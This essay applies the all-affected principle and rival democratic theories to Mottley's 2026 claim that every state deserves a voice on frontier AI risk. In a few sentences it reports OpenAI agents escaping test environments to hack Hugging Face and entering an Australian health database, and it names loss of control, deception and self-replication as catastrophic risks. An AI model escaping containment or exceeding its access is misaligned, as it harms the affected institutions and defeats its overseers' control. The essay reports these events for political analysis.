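# The all-affected principle and the claim of every state to a voice on catastrophic AI risk

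## The claim that every state should have a voice on frontier AI

On 24 September 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence will "affect every State", and that its rules should therefore be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her reasoning follows the all-affected principle from democratic theory, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Theorists usually apply the principle to persons, but Mottley applied it to states, including her own, which does not build the technology.

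AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026); four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Governments wanted quite different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) presents Mottley's words alongside those of ten other governments, including South Africa, whose foreign minister linked Africa's claim to the continent's critical minerals. Mottley's argument does not depend on minerals and, if it is sound, applies to any state whose people the technology can harm, however little that state contributes to building it.

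### Frontier AI and the few who build it

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A system can therefore fall behind the frontier without changing, as newer systems surpass it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also defines the term by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. Its definition is somewhat broader, and includes specialised models and agents, which are systems that developers build on top of a model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

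Very few organisations can make such systems, because training one takes enormous computing power and data. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Computing power is only a proxy for who builds the best models, but few firms build them. The US government's testing centre has agreements to examine new models before release with five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

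Companies decide what frontier AI to train, how to test it and when to release it. The government of a developer state, where such companies build their systems, could overrule them by law but need not. In an executive order of June 2026, the US federal government asked developers to voluntarily give it up to 30 days of access before a release, and expressly stated that the order created no licensing requirement. A government with no such company in its territory can regulate little beyond what people buy and use within its borders.

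### Catastrophic risk as an externality

Catastrophic risk is a chance of global harm, up to human extinction, that is very hard or impossible to reverse. For AI, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh trace it mainly to loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception and self-replication by such systems, and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They concede that nobody understands well what conditions would trigger a catastrophe, whereas criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already do measurable harm. This weakness in the evidence does not rule out the risk, but it leaves room for argument about how large the risk is and whether it falls evenly on all countries.

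In economics, an externality is a cost or risk that a decision places on people who take no part in it. Someone who stores fireworks in the cellar of a terraced house creates one for the neighbours, even if the house never burns. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, made a similar point about AI in November 2026 when he said that developers may build models in a couple of places, but the risk can travel anywhere. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports his figures on countries' readiness for that risk: high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six.

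There had already been small examples that year. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Neither event was close to a catastrophe, but the Australian case fits Gill's description, because an American company made the choices and an Australian public body bore the consequences.

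The two ordinary remedies that Mottley herself has endorsed would do very little against a catastrophe. At a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November, she agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Both make sense for a hacked bank, but compensation requires that somebody is left to pay and somebody to receive it, and a switch in Bridgetown stops only the models that Barbados has bought. If Barbadians are to have any influence over a risk that arises in California or Hangzhou, they need it before the event and outside their own borders.

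### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN has a forum in which every state can speak about AI. Its members promised one in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, and the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus the following year. Until then, governments had made international AI policy mostly in smaller groups such as the G7 and the OECD. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate.

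That mandate gives the Dialogue no power to make decisions. In the wording quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue exists "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions, with a view to development goals and the digital divide.

Sources differ on how many attended the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk! gives over 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. Even the lowest country count is more than four-fifths of the UN's 193 members. More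 tellingly, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Bridgetown that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. That is about two-thirds of those present.

The session followed six months of consultations and over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the computers, skills and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Many states may therefore want a seat mainly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

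The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. It lists four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, and catastrophic risk is not among them. The four are that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks; that wide gaps in infrastructure and skills persist; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout; and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

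The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the UN's smallest members, will lead the next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have a harder job than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, to inform a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after New York unless the General Assembly renews it.

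### Voice, vote and veto

The Dialogue brings all countries together on "formally equal terms" (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). How much that equality means depends on what each participant gets.

A party has a *voice* if those who decide must inform it, hear it and answer it before they decide, though a voice gives it no power to settle the matter. A party has a *vote* if its choice is counted in making the decision. A party has a *veto* if it can stop a decision alone, as every member can under a consensus rule. Mottley's "opportunity to shape" the rules can easily be read as a voice and could be read as a vote, but it does not obviously require a veto.

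By these definitions, the Dialogue gives states a hearing, which is only one part of a voice. No company has to inform the delegates before it releases a model, and no developer state has to respond to what they say. If the co-chairs of the 2027 consultations work by consensus, as the General Assembly did when it created the Dialogue, every state will be able to veto a text but will still lack a full voice on any model.

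### The argument in steps

Mottley's sentence moves from "affect" to "shape" in one stride. Several steps lie between the two, and they can fail separately:

1. Frontier AI exposes people in every state to serious risk, up to and including catastrophe.
2. People whom a decision seriously affects have an entitlement to influence it.
3. Their states may exercise that entitlement for them.
4. The influence due to them includes a voice in the bodies that govern frontier AI.

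Therefore every state has a claim to a voice in those bodies.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about exposure to risk. It requires that the risk reach every state, because a country the risk did not reach would have no claim to a voice on this basis. It can be true even if no one has been harmed yet and the odds of harm differ from place to place.

Premise 2 is the all-affected principle with the word "seriously" added. Without some such limit, the principle would entitle most people to a say in most decisions, because most decisions affect most people a little. The premise also supplies the argument's moral claim, which philosophers have attacked and defended at length. Someone could accept all the claims about the dangers of AI and still hold that people endangered by a decision have a right to protection or redress, but no right to take part in making it.

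Premise 3 brings in governments. A fisherman in Barbados has the entitlement, if anybody does, and Mottley's government proposes to use it on his behalf. That seems natural enough where citizens can vote their government out, but much less so where they can't, and the General Assembly seats both kinds of government without distinction.

Premise 4 has a gap, because the risk comes from companies' decisions to train and release particular models. The bodies that govern frontier AI don't make those decisions, and a voice in such a body influences a company only as far as the body itself does. The premise also doesn't specify which bodies count. In September 2026 the United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents. If the rules that actually bind developers come from arrangements like that one, the argument supports a claim to be heard there as well, and a seat in Geneva would not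 satisfy it. The United States will probably resist, since its science adviser told the Security Council that same month that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

A state's claim to a voice is a reason that others owe an answer to, but stronger reasons may outweigh it. Two practical objections may provide such reasons. One is that a state's voice will be merely symbolic if the state cannot build frontier AI, test it, or withhold anything its developers need. The other is that a body open to every state lets those with little to lose from a failed agreement hold up rules that others urgently need.

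### A claim of right and a claim about results

People who favour wide participation often give a different reason for it, which is that it makes the rules work better. The co-chairs' statement that nobody can govern AI alone is an example. The UN's scientific panel provided evidence for this view in November 2026, when it pointed out that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean, and that countries which test the models in their own languages can show where they fail. This gives developers a reason to listen to testers in those countries that doesn't depend on any view about democracy.

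This claim is separate from the case from better results. Suppose that the United States and China together wrote the best possible rules for frontier AI and enforced them. Including other states could not improve the results, but Mottley's complaint would still stand, because Barbadians would be living under a risk that others had decided on for them without asking. Better results could even be a reason to exclude some states. The Center on International Cooperation observes that the inclusiveness that gives a universal forum its legitimacy also makes agreement harder to reach. If that effect were large enough, the case from better results would favour a smaller forum. That case depends on evidence about how forums perform, and it supports inviting whoever is useful.

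The practical objections therefore affect the two claims differently. If a state without laboratories or testers would change nothing by speaking, the prospect of better results is no reason to include it. The state can still have a right to speak, just as a tenant has a right to a hearing before an eviction even when she will probably lose. Obstruction is a harder problem for the claim of right, because the people the right protects are the same people a catastrophe would kill, and most of them would presumably choose safety over being consulted.

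## The all-affected principle: what it says and whom it includes

Mottley's argument assumes that people seriously affected by a decision are entitled to influence it. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law about "what touches all", but many theorists credit its modern form to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In 1970 Dahl wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government".

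He defended the principle modestly, calling it "very likely the best general principle of inclusion that you are likely to find", and he saw it behind slogans that democrats already accepted, such as "No taxation without representation". Fung and Gray (2024) point out in *The All-Affected Principle* that he almost immediately began to list its awkward consequences.

Under the all-affected principle, electorates would have to change with the subject. Three people in the same city may all have a stake in its schools, while only one has a stake in a zoning decision. Followed strictly, the principle would deny the other two a vote on zoning and give every decision its own set of voters. Dahl thought that this pull towards separate bodies for separate problems helped explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 political entities, and why the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under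 eleven layers of government. The principle also seems to favour unequal voting power. If a heavy taxpayer has more at stake in the budget than a light one, it isn't obvious why each should have one vote.

The implication of the principle that later writers remember best came from a friend of Dahl's in Latin America, who told him half seriously that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because the results affected his country so profoundly. Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in this. Fung and Gray note that billions of new voters would swamp the American electorate, but also that people abroad whom American policy has harmed have good cause for complaint. Mottley's claim has the same form as the friend's, but she asks only for a part in shaping the rules for one technology.

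### The boundary problem

Democracy needs some principle of inclusion because people cannot settle by vote who belongs to the group entitled to decide. They would first have to know who may take part in that vote, and if they voted on that too, the same question would arise again, without end. Theorists call this the boundary problem.

Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the government in London represented the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded those borders as a kind of international gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and another referendum could not have settled the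 matter, because they would have disagreed about who could vote in it.

Taking existing borders as given avoids the regress, but it excludes foreigners whom a decision puts at risk. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear power station on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled its location and upkeep through their parliament. Danes had hardly any democratic influence over either, even though all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the plant and Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. If only a state's own citizens count, this arrangement was not undemocratic. Mottley's complaint about frontier AI is the same as the Danes', but on a larger scale.

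The all-affected principle appears to avoid the regress because it selects participants by a fact about them that holds before anybody votes. Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering article on the boundary problem in 1983, denied that it could work. He argued that somebody would first have to decide who was affected, and that deciding this democratically would start the regress again. Arrhenius replies that nobody needs to vote on it, because who is affected depends on the evidence and on a theory of which effects matter, just as utilitarians don't vote on what well-being is. That seems logically right, but in practice governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and whoever rules on that disagreement also decides who participates.

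### Goodin's argument: from some people to everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that the only coherent version of the principle gives nearly everybody a say in nearly every decision. Even critics of the principle, such as Lagerspetz in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), have accepted his reasoning and used it to argue against the principle.

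Most people would take "affected" to mean *actually* affected, but on that reading it may be impossible to know whom to include in a decision until it has been made. Suppose a town can afford one bypass and has to route it past either the northern farms or the southern ones. Leaving everyone else aside, the decision actually affects only the farmers who end up beside the road, so the town cannot identify them until it has chosen the route, which is too late to include them. If each group would vote to keep the road away, whichever group decides will be the wrong one. For example, if the northern farmers decide, the road goes south, and the southern farmers should have decided instead. The obvious remedy, which Lagerspetz draws from a similar case, is to include both groups, since each has something to lose from one of the options.

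But someone also had to choose which options to list. The town could have considered a tunnel, or spending the money on a hospital, and these would affect other people. If the principle covered only the listed options, whoever wrote the list could exclude people by leaving out the options that would affect them. Goodin therefore applied the principle to setting the agenda as well. In his version, a person gets a say if "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" could affect her.

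When the agenda is open, there is little basis for excluding anyone. Money or time spent on one purpose could have been spent on another, so almost everyone on earth has a possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepted this result, writing that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...".

He also thought that including too many people would do no harm. Lagerspetz illustrates this reasoning with a decision that affects a thousand people, but on which a million others may also vote. If people vote only on their interests, the million have no reason to prefer either side, so they will vote at random and cancel one another out, and the thousand will decide the outcome. Even on that assumption, a million random votes typically leave a margin of around a thousand one way or the other, and they will defeat a unanimous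 thousand about one time in six. Lagerspetz's own objection is that the assumption is false, because people often vote from prejudice, a mistaken idea of their interests, or disapproval of how others live. The million can then outvote the thousand.

Goodin considered several ways to narrow the principle and thought only one was sound, which was to change "possibly affected" to "probably affected". Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, reports that even Goodin found the amended version still very expansive. Applied to AI, the amended version includes people whose jobs or public services a new model will probably change, but nobody can show that any particular model will probably cause a catastrophe. The people of Barbados would therefore be included because of the lesser harms but not because of a possible catastrophe, unless exposure to a risk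 itself counts as being affected.

Since a world electorate for everything is impractical, Goodin also described two arrangements that might come closest to it. The second-best is a limited world government on top of existing states, specialising in appeals from people affected by states in which they have no vote. The third-best is a system of international law that obliges states to compensate outsiders whose interests they have affected without letting them take part. Compensation is no help against a catastrophe. An appeals body could help, but only if people could appeal before a company trained or released the AI system. An ordinary court of appeal would usually be too late because it reviews what others have already done.

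Goodin has since described something less sweeping. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin, 2024) argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because they had the most frequent, certain and far-reaching dealings with one another. In a sealed country, such as Japan shortly before Commodore Perry arrived, residents would have been the right electorate on any principle. Distance no longer protects people from decisions made elsewhere, so distant people should have votes too. But where only some of a state's laws affect them, there may be a case for letting them vote on just those laws, much as federations divide subjects between levels of government. A Barbadian might then vote on American AI law but not on American schools.

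### Does the principle still draw a boundary?

People were drawn to the all-affected principle because they hoped it would settle where one decision-making group should end and another begin. Lagerspetz objects that it no longer does this if everyone ideally belongs to every group. Any workable arrangement has to leave somebody out, and the principle doesn't determine whom. Nor can we simply pick the largest practical group. If humanity as a whole can't take a decision, it doesn't follow that a nation should take it in preference to a town, because whatever ruled out the world may rule out the nation too. So the difficulty of holding a world vote on frontier AI is no argument for leaving the matter to the American and Chinese governments.

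Arrhenius resists the objection by counting a person as affected if the options under consideration differ in how well or badly they would leave her. If one policy would take ten units of whatever matters from a group and the other would take nothing, the group has ten units at stake whichever policy wins. People who would have a stake only in some other choice don't count. This removes the circularity without including everyone in the world, but it brings back the problem of who sets the list of options, since they can exclude people by keeping the list narrow. The way to deal with this is to treat setting the list as a separate decision and ask whom that decision affects.

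### Upstream and downstream decisions

Koenig-Archibugi builds his answer on this idea. He keeps Goodin's formula, including the word "probably", but denies that it includes everyone in every decision, because decision-makers rarely start with an open agenda. Others have already limited their money, legal powers or mandate, and perhaps their sense of what is feasible. A body with few options can usually affect few people. "Any possible agenda" should therefore mean any agenda still possible within the constraints set by earlier decisions.

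He distinguishes four kinds of decision in global policy. People frame something as a problem that needs urgent action; they choose or create an institution to deal with it; the institution adopts policies; and officials carry the policies out. Framing affects virtually everyone, because it determines where the world's attention and money go. The choice of institution affects very many people. Later decisions usually affect fewer, since an organisation has a limited subject and budget, and an official who runs a single project may control only a fixed sum for a defined group. The order is not strict, and later decisions can influence earlier ones.

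Koenig-Archibugi applied the scheme to policy against child labour, tracing it from nineteenth-century reformers through the International Labour Organization to a project in the Mirzapur district of northern India. By the time the policy reached the villages, others had long since decided that the aim was to abolish child labour, partly by punishing employers. About 60 parents he interviewed there saw children's work rather differently, and one of their high priorities was schools where the teachers turned up and did not discriminate by poverty or caste. He found significant shortfalls in democratic control at all four levels.

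The case also shows that influence over later decisions does not make up for exclusion from earlier ones. Villagers who help to run a project have not thereby had a say in its purpose. The most inclusive level is also the hardest to organise, because ideas about what counts as a global problem spread so diffusely that it may be impossible to identify who controls them.

The UN's Global Dialogue works mostly at that level, where delegates argue over what the problem is. States are unlikely to create an international organisation for something they don't see as a problem, or that they think such organisations cannot help with. The co-chairs' four areas of emerging agreement left out catastrophic risk, and an issue dropped at this point may never reach a body with the power to act on it.

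### Training a system and launching a product

Suppose the developer states are deciding whether companies may train systems above some level of capability, and under what safeguards. They are considering three proposals: a ban, permission provided that outside inspectors approve the containment and can halt the training, and permission without conditions. Each proposal would leave a different chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe could reach every country, which is the first premise of Mottley's argument, then everyone has something at stake in the decision, including a fisherman in Barbados and a programmer in Hangzhou.

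People also stand to gain from more capable systems. A ban might deprive a patient of a drug that such a system would have discovered. Lagerspetz holds that only harms give people a right to take part, so the patient's lost cure may not count. It does count on Arrhenius's test, because the options leave the patient better or worse off. The dispute doesn't change the size of the group in this case, because the risk of harm already includes the patient. But it does matter for what the group may want, since some of those entitled to a voice on training will use it to ask for more AI sooner.

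All three proposals are under consideration, and the choice among them affects everyone, so the argument here does not depend on Goodin's open agenda. A person who finds it absurd to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything" can still accept that everyone has a claim to influence this particular decision.

Now suppose the states have chosen the second proposal and it works. A company has trained a model under the safeguards and wants to use it for a telephone service in Kenya that tells callers whether they should see a doctor. It can launch at once, wait until it has tested the service properly in Swahili, offer it only through clinics, or drop the idea. The choice affects the people who would call, their families, the nurses who would see the patients it referred, and the company's own staff and rivals. It does not affect the fisherman in Barbados, because none of these options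 can change much for him. Barbados therefore has no claim on this basis to a voice in the decision, and neither does the United States, although the model was built there.

The company should consult Kenyan patients and nurses, and it might well do so. But consulting them would not satisfy their claim to a say on training, for the same reason as in Mirzapur.

The affected group grows again if the company launches its service by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because people anywhere can then copy and alter it. If the model is good at breaking into computers, a launch in Nairobi could affect a hospital in Lima. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government database in 2026 shows that a system's effects do not always stay where its developer intended. Keeping the downstream group small takes a constraint that works in practice, not only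 a written rule.

Much of that constraint is currently missing because the US executive order of June 2026 is voluntary. When a California company decides to train a more capable system, its government has barely limited its options. By Koenig-Archibugi's reasoning, this makes the company's decision an upstream one, and everyone it endangers has a claim to influence it. A binding rule would redirect much of that claim from the company to whoever made the rule, which gives companies that don't want to answer to the whole world a reason to want one.

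### How versions of the principle differ

The example assumed answers to several questions that divide supporters of the principle, the first being whose decisions it covers. Dahl wrote only of governments. Fung and Gray open their discussion with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and worsens in others, and neither the Texas government nor the US government stops him. On Dahl's wording, the people harmed by the worse weather have a complaint against the US government for failing to act. On broader versions, which cover companies, charities and even individuals, they also have one against the billionaire. Frontier AI companies are in much the same position as him. Some theorists would go further and apply the principle to power in general, including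 cases where nobody formally decides anything, such as when a legislature leaves other people exposed to the risks of AI by never debating it.

The principle also depends on what counts as being affected. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether any interest will do or only especially significant ones, and whether the effect must be actual, probable or possible. Almost every version has to exclude some effects. Arrhenius, for example, would give a man no power over what his neighbours read or do in bed, even if it made him sincerely miserable. Mark Warren limits the principle to a person's essential interests in developing her abilities and in governing her own life together with others (*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren, 2024). Someone who stands to lose her food, shelter or security has a strong claim, while a cinema-goer who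 can't get a seat has none. The word "seriously" in Mottley's second premise also limits which effects count, and staying alive must rank near the top of any such list of interests.

In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) sets the limit by the state's powers, arguing that a state should include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions it has the legal authority and the capacity to take. This test suits AI quite well, because the United States could regulate the AI companies in its territory and Barbados could not. The remaining difficulty is whether an AI catastrophe counts as foreseeable, since researchers have described how one might happen but cannot say when it would happen or how likely it is.

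Versions of the principle also differ over what kind of influence affected people should have. Goodin thinks first of votes. Others accept a chance to speak in a council, legal standing, protest, or a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect outsiders. This difference matters for a well-known objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose marriage to a woman whose choice will greatly affect them all. Nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that the principle never required such a vote, since the suitors may plead their case and send flowers while the woman keeps a veto. Warren adds that imposing a husband on her would violate the very self-government that the principle exists to protect. He responds similarly to the charge that everyone must vote on everything, arguing that it assumes every effect, however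 slight, earns a person an equal vote.

The reply makes the principle less useful to those who rely on it, because if influence can mean anything from a letter to a veto, the principle alone barely specifies what Barbados should get. It also leaves open whether to share influence equally among all who pass some threshold or in proportion to what each has at stake.

### Warning sign, yardstick or foundation

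People who accept the same version of the principle can still give it different weight. Fung and Gray distinguish three uses of it, the weakest of which is as a warning sign. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no means of influencing it, something may be wrong, and we should look into it. The real wrong may turn out to be something other than their lack of influence. Joseph Carens, who writes on the ethics of migration, thinks the most important questions about immigration policy are about what to decide, not who takes part in deciding. Someone could likewise hold that Barbadians have a right to safety from AI but not to a say in it.

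Other theorists use the principle to judge and design institutions. Koenig-Archibugi, for example, compares arrangements that all fall short of it and asks which comes closer. The impossibility of a world electorate does not refute the principle when it is used this way, because it still gives a reason to rank a deal between two governments below the same deal with a procedure for hearing and answering everyone else. Lagerspetz warns that such rankings become unclear when an arrangement is better in one respect and worse in another, such as a forum that admits every state but has no influence on any company. He is right, but many comparisons are easier than that.

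In its most ambitious use, the principle is the foundation of democracy, the reason anyone should have a say in anything. Goodin and Warren explore it in this role, while Anna Stilz, Laura Valentini and Melissa Williams argue against it.

Mottley claims an entitlement, not just a reason to investigate, so her argument depends on treating the all-affected principle as more than a warning sign. It doesn't require the principle to be the foundation of democracy. A person can believe that democracy ultimately rests on equal citizenship, or on something else, and still think that outsiders should have some input into decisions that endanger them. Carol Gould, another political philosopher, uses the principle in this middle way. She would give affected outsiders democratic input, though not necessarily fully equal rights of participation, and an "opportunity to shape" the rules need not mean more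 than that.

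## Rival principles: being bound, contributing and self-government

Mottley's second premise is that people seriously affected by a decision are entitled to influence it. Many philosophers could agree that a Barbadian has good reason to worry about frontier AI and still reject this premise. Some think a person earns a say when rules bind her, or when she helps sustain whatever the decision would change. Others think she has a right not to suffer serious harm, which is different from a right to help run other people's affairs.

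### Being bound by the rules

The all-subjected principle holds that the people who should have a say in a body's rules are those whom the rules bind or the body coerces. This fits ordinary democratic practice quite well. A resident of Sweden has to obey Swedish law, and the state will punish her if she doesn't, so she can demand a part in making it. A Dane in Copenhagen can mostly ignore Swedish law, even if a Swedish power station worries him. Fung and Gray note that, since Locke and Rousseau, the need to justify a government's power to command has been a central argument for giving citizens political rights.

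The all-subjected principle also seems to give a smaller electorate. The philosopher Nancy Fraser turned to it because she thought the butterfly effect undermined the all-affected principle, which cannot single out any particular group if everything affects everyone, however slightly. But she thought people could be subject not only to states but also to global bodies whose rules shape their lives, such as the World Trade Organization.

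Her objection does little to weaken a claim about catastrophe. Butterfly effects are a problem because they are slight and nobody can trace them, and the word "seriously" in the premise already excludes slight effects. Serious effects can also be hard to trace. *The boundaries of transnational democracy*, an article that looks for alternatives to the all-affected principle, cites the HIV/AIDS epidemic, which crossed every border but had no obvious decision-makers for its victims to hold to account. The effects of frontier AI are easier to trace because a handful of well-known companies train the systems.

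The all-subjected principle doesn't keep the electorate small either. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin observes that states apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad. States have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, anywhere, and many now claim the same right over planning terrorism. Under the all-subjected principle, those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws. As Carens (2024) recounts in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh went further. He argued that border controls coerce everyone who might want to cross the border, so all of these people have a claim to help decide how closed it should be.

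Laura Valentini doubts that coercion deserves special status. In *Who Should Decide? Beyond the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2024), she argues that threats and effects can both reduce a person's control over her life, threats by bending her will and effects by taking away her options, sometimes drastically. She also finds it hard to measure how subject anyone is to a law. The command "don't steal in Britain, or Britain will punish you" applies equally to a Londoner and to someone who never visits Britain. The Londoner only has more occasions to break it, which seems to be a fact about how much the law is likely to affect him.

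Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, try to reconstruct the all-subjected principle sympathetically, but they find serious difficulties even with what they consider the most credible account of being subject to the law. They propose treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it anyway. Having to obey a law would then be one important way of being affected by it. Valentini rejects both principles as general rules, so she does not accept this proposal.

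For a country in Barbados's position, the all-subjected principle gives some odd results. Suppose the US Congress made it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to steal the weights of a frontier model. The law would bind Barbadians, so they would have a claim to a say in a measure that protects them, but they would have no claim to a say in the decision to let a company train the model. The principle even favours a developer state that doesn't legislate. The voluntary US executive order binds nobody in Barbados, so it gives nobody there grounds for complaint, although the lack of a binding rule is a large part of what they could object to.

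Abizadeh's reasoning suggests a way to include outsiders after all. In the novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire cools the planet from Texas, and a foreign government sends soldiers to stop him. If a government tried this at an American data centre, the American police and probably the army would resist. The United States therefore coerces outsiders over frontier AI, in the sense that it would use force to stop them from interfering with it.

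But an example from Valentini counts against this. If a stranger insists on entering her flat, the police may keep him out, and nobody thinks that he should first have had a say in her decision. That is plainly right for an ordinary flat, but much less clear if she keeps explosives there and the stranger lives upstairs. Whether the police need the stranger's agreement to use force seems to depend on whether what she does in the flat is hers alone to decide, and we can't determine that from the all-subjected principle.

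### Contributing to a shared arrangement

People sometimes claim a say in an arrangement because they have contributed to it. A member who has paid into a housing cooperative for ten years can reasonably object if the others rewrite its terms without her, even if the new terms leave her no worse off. On this principle, contributors should have a say in changes to the arrangement, but people who are merely affected by it need not.

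Fung and Gray attribute this view to Valentini because of what she wrote about the 2016 referendum on Britain's European Union membership. She was an Italian citizen who had lived in Britain for years but had no vote. In their summary, she was entitled to some influence because she had contributed to the arrangements that sustain the country. Her own chapter hardly supports this reading. She considers the idea that long cooperation had made residents like her "moral" citizens, but concludes that it does little to explain the unfairness they felt, since most could have become British citizens and voted.

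Her explanation starts with the American presidential election of the same year, which she thought mattered more to her than Brexit did. She could leave Britain, and eventually moved to Germany, but nobody could move out of reach of an American president. If being affected entitled people to a say, her exclusion from the American election should have troubled her at least as much, but it troubled her considerably less.

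She gives two reasons for the difference. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas letting the whole world vote for the American president would be unworkable in a world of separate states. Also, EU citizens had moved to Britain on the understanding that their EU rights would protect them, and Britain was changing that implicit deal on its own. She admits the second reason is open to dispute, because every member state had always had the right to leave.

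Both reasons rest on a more general view that no single principle settles who should decide. A university department might choose a new colleague by a vote of the whole department, through a small committee, or with outside experts, and the best method depends on the department. The candidates get no say, although they have the most at stake. On this view, democracy is a family of institutions that serve other values, such as equality, stability and basic rights, under suitable conditions. Being affected bears mainly on *how* people should decide. Those making a decision should usually consider the interests of the people it affects, whether or not they let them take part.

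One person's feelings about two votes are weak evidence against a principle. People often resent an exclusion less when they see no practical alternative, so Valentini's calm about the American election may show only that practicality outweighed a real claim. Her point about feasibility also supports Mottley's case. A world election on AI is unworkable, but every state could feasibly be given a hearing before a developer state approves more dangerous training. The Global Dialogue has already given most governments a seat. In feasibility, a voice on frontier AI is therefore closer to the Brexit vote than to the American election.

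The contribution principle would change which countries have the best claims. South Africa could point to the continent's minerals, as its foreign minister did, and other countries could point to their people who label data or write the text that models learn from. Barbados could point to little, but a country that contributes nothing can still lose everyone who lives there. Claims based on contribution also don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. A country that supplies minerals may be due a better price, a share of the returns or a say over the terms of supply even if AI is perfectly safe.

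The idea of a broken deal doesn't explain why every state should have a voice on catastrophic AI risk. If Barbados had built its clinics around an American model, it could fairly object when the company changed the terms. But it would be objecting to the loss of a service, and a country that had never bought the service couldn't object to a catastrophe on those grounds.

### Self-government and its limits

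A more direct objection to outsiders' claims rests on a people's right to govern itself. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz (2024) argues that letting everyone affected take part can damage this right and often protects outsiders poorly.

She thinks that a people is self-governing when its members value their common political enterprise and broadly accept how it runs, even where they dislike particular decisions. Giving everyone a vote doesn't ensure this. If the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany in 1945 because an American majority carried a referendum in which Americans and Germans had equal votes, the Germans would have lost their self-government even though they all had a vote.

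A share in a world electorate wouldn't give anyone much control either. Stilz compares such an electorate to friends at a restaurant who vote on what each of them will eat. In a world vote on AI, all the people of Barbados together would hold roughly one vote in 29,000.

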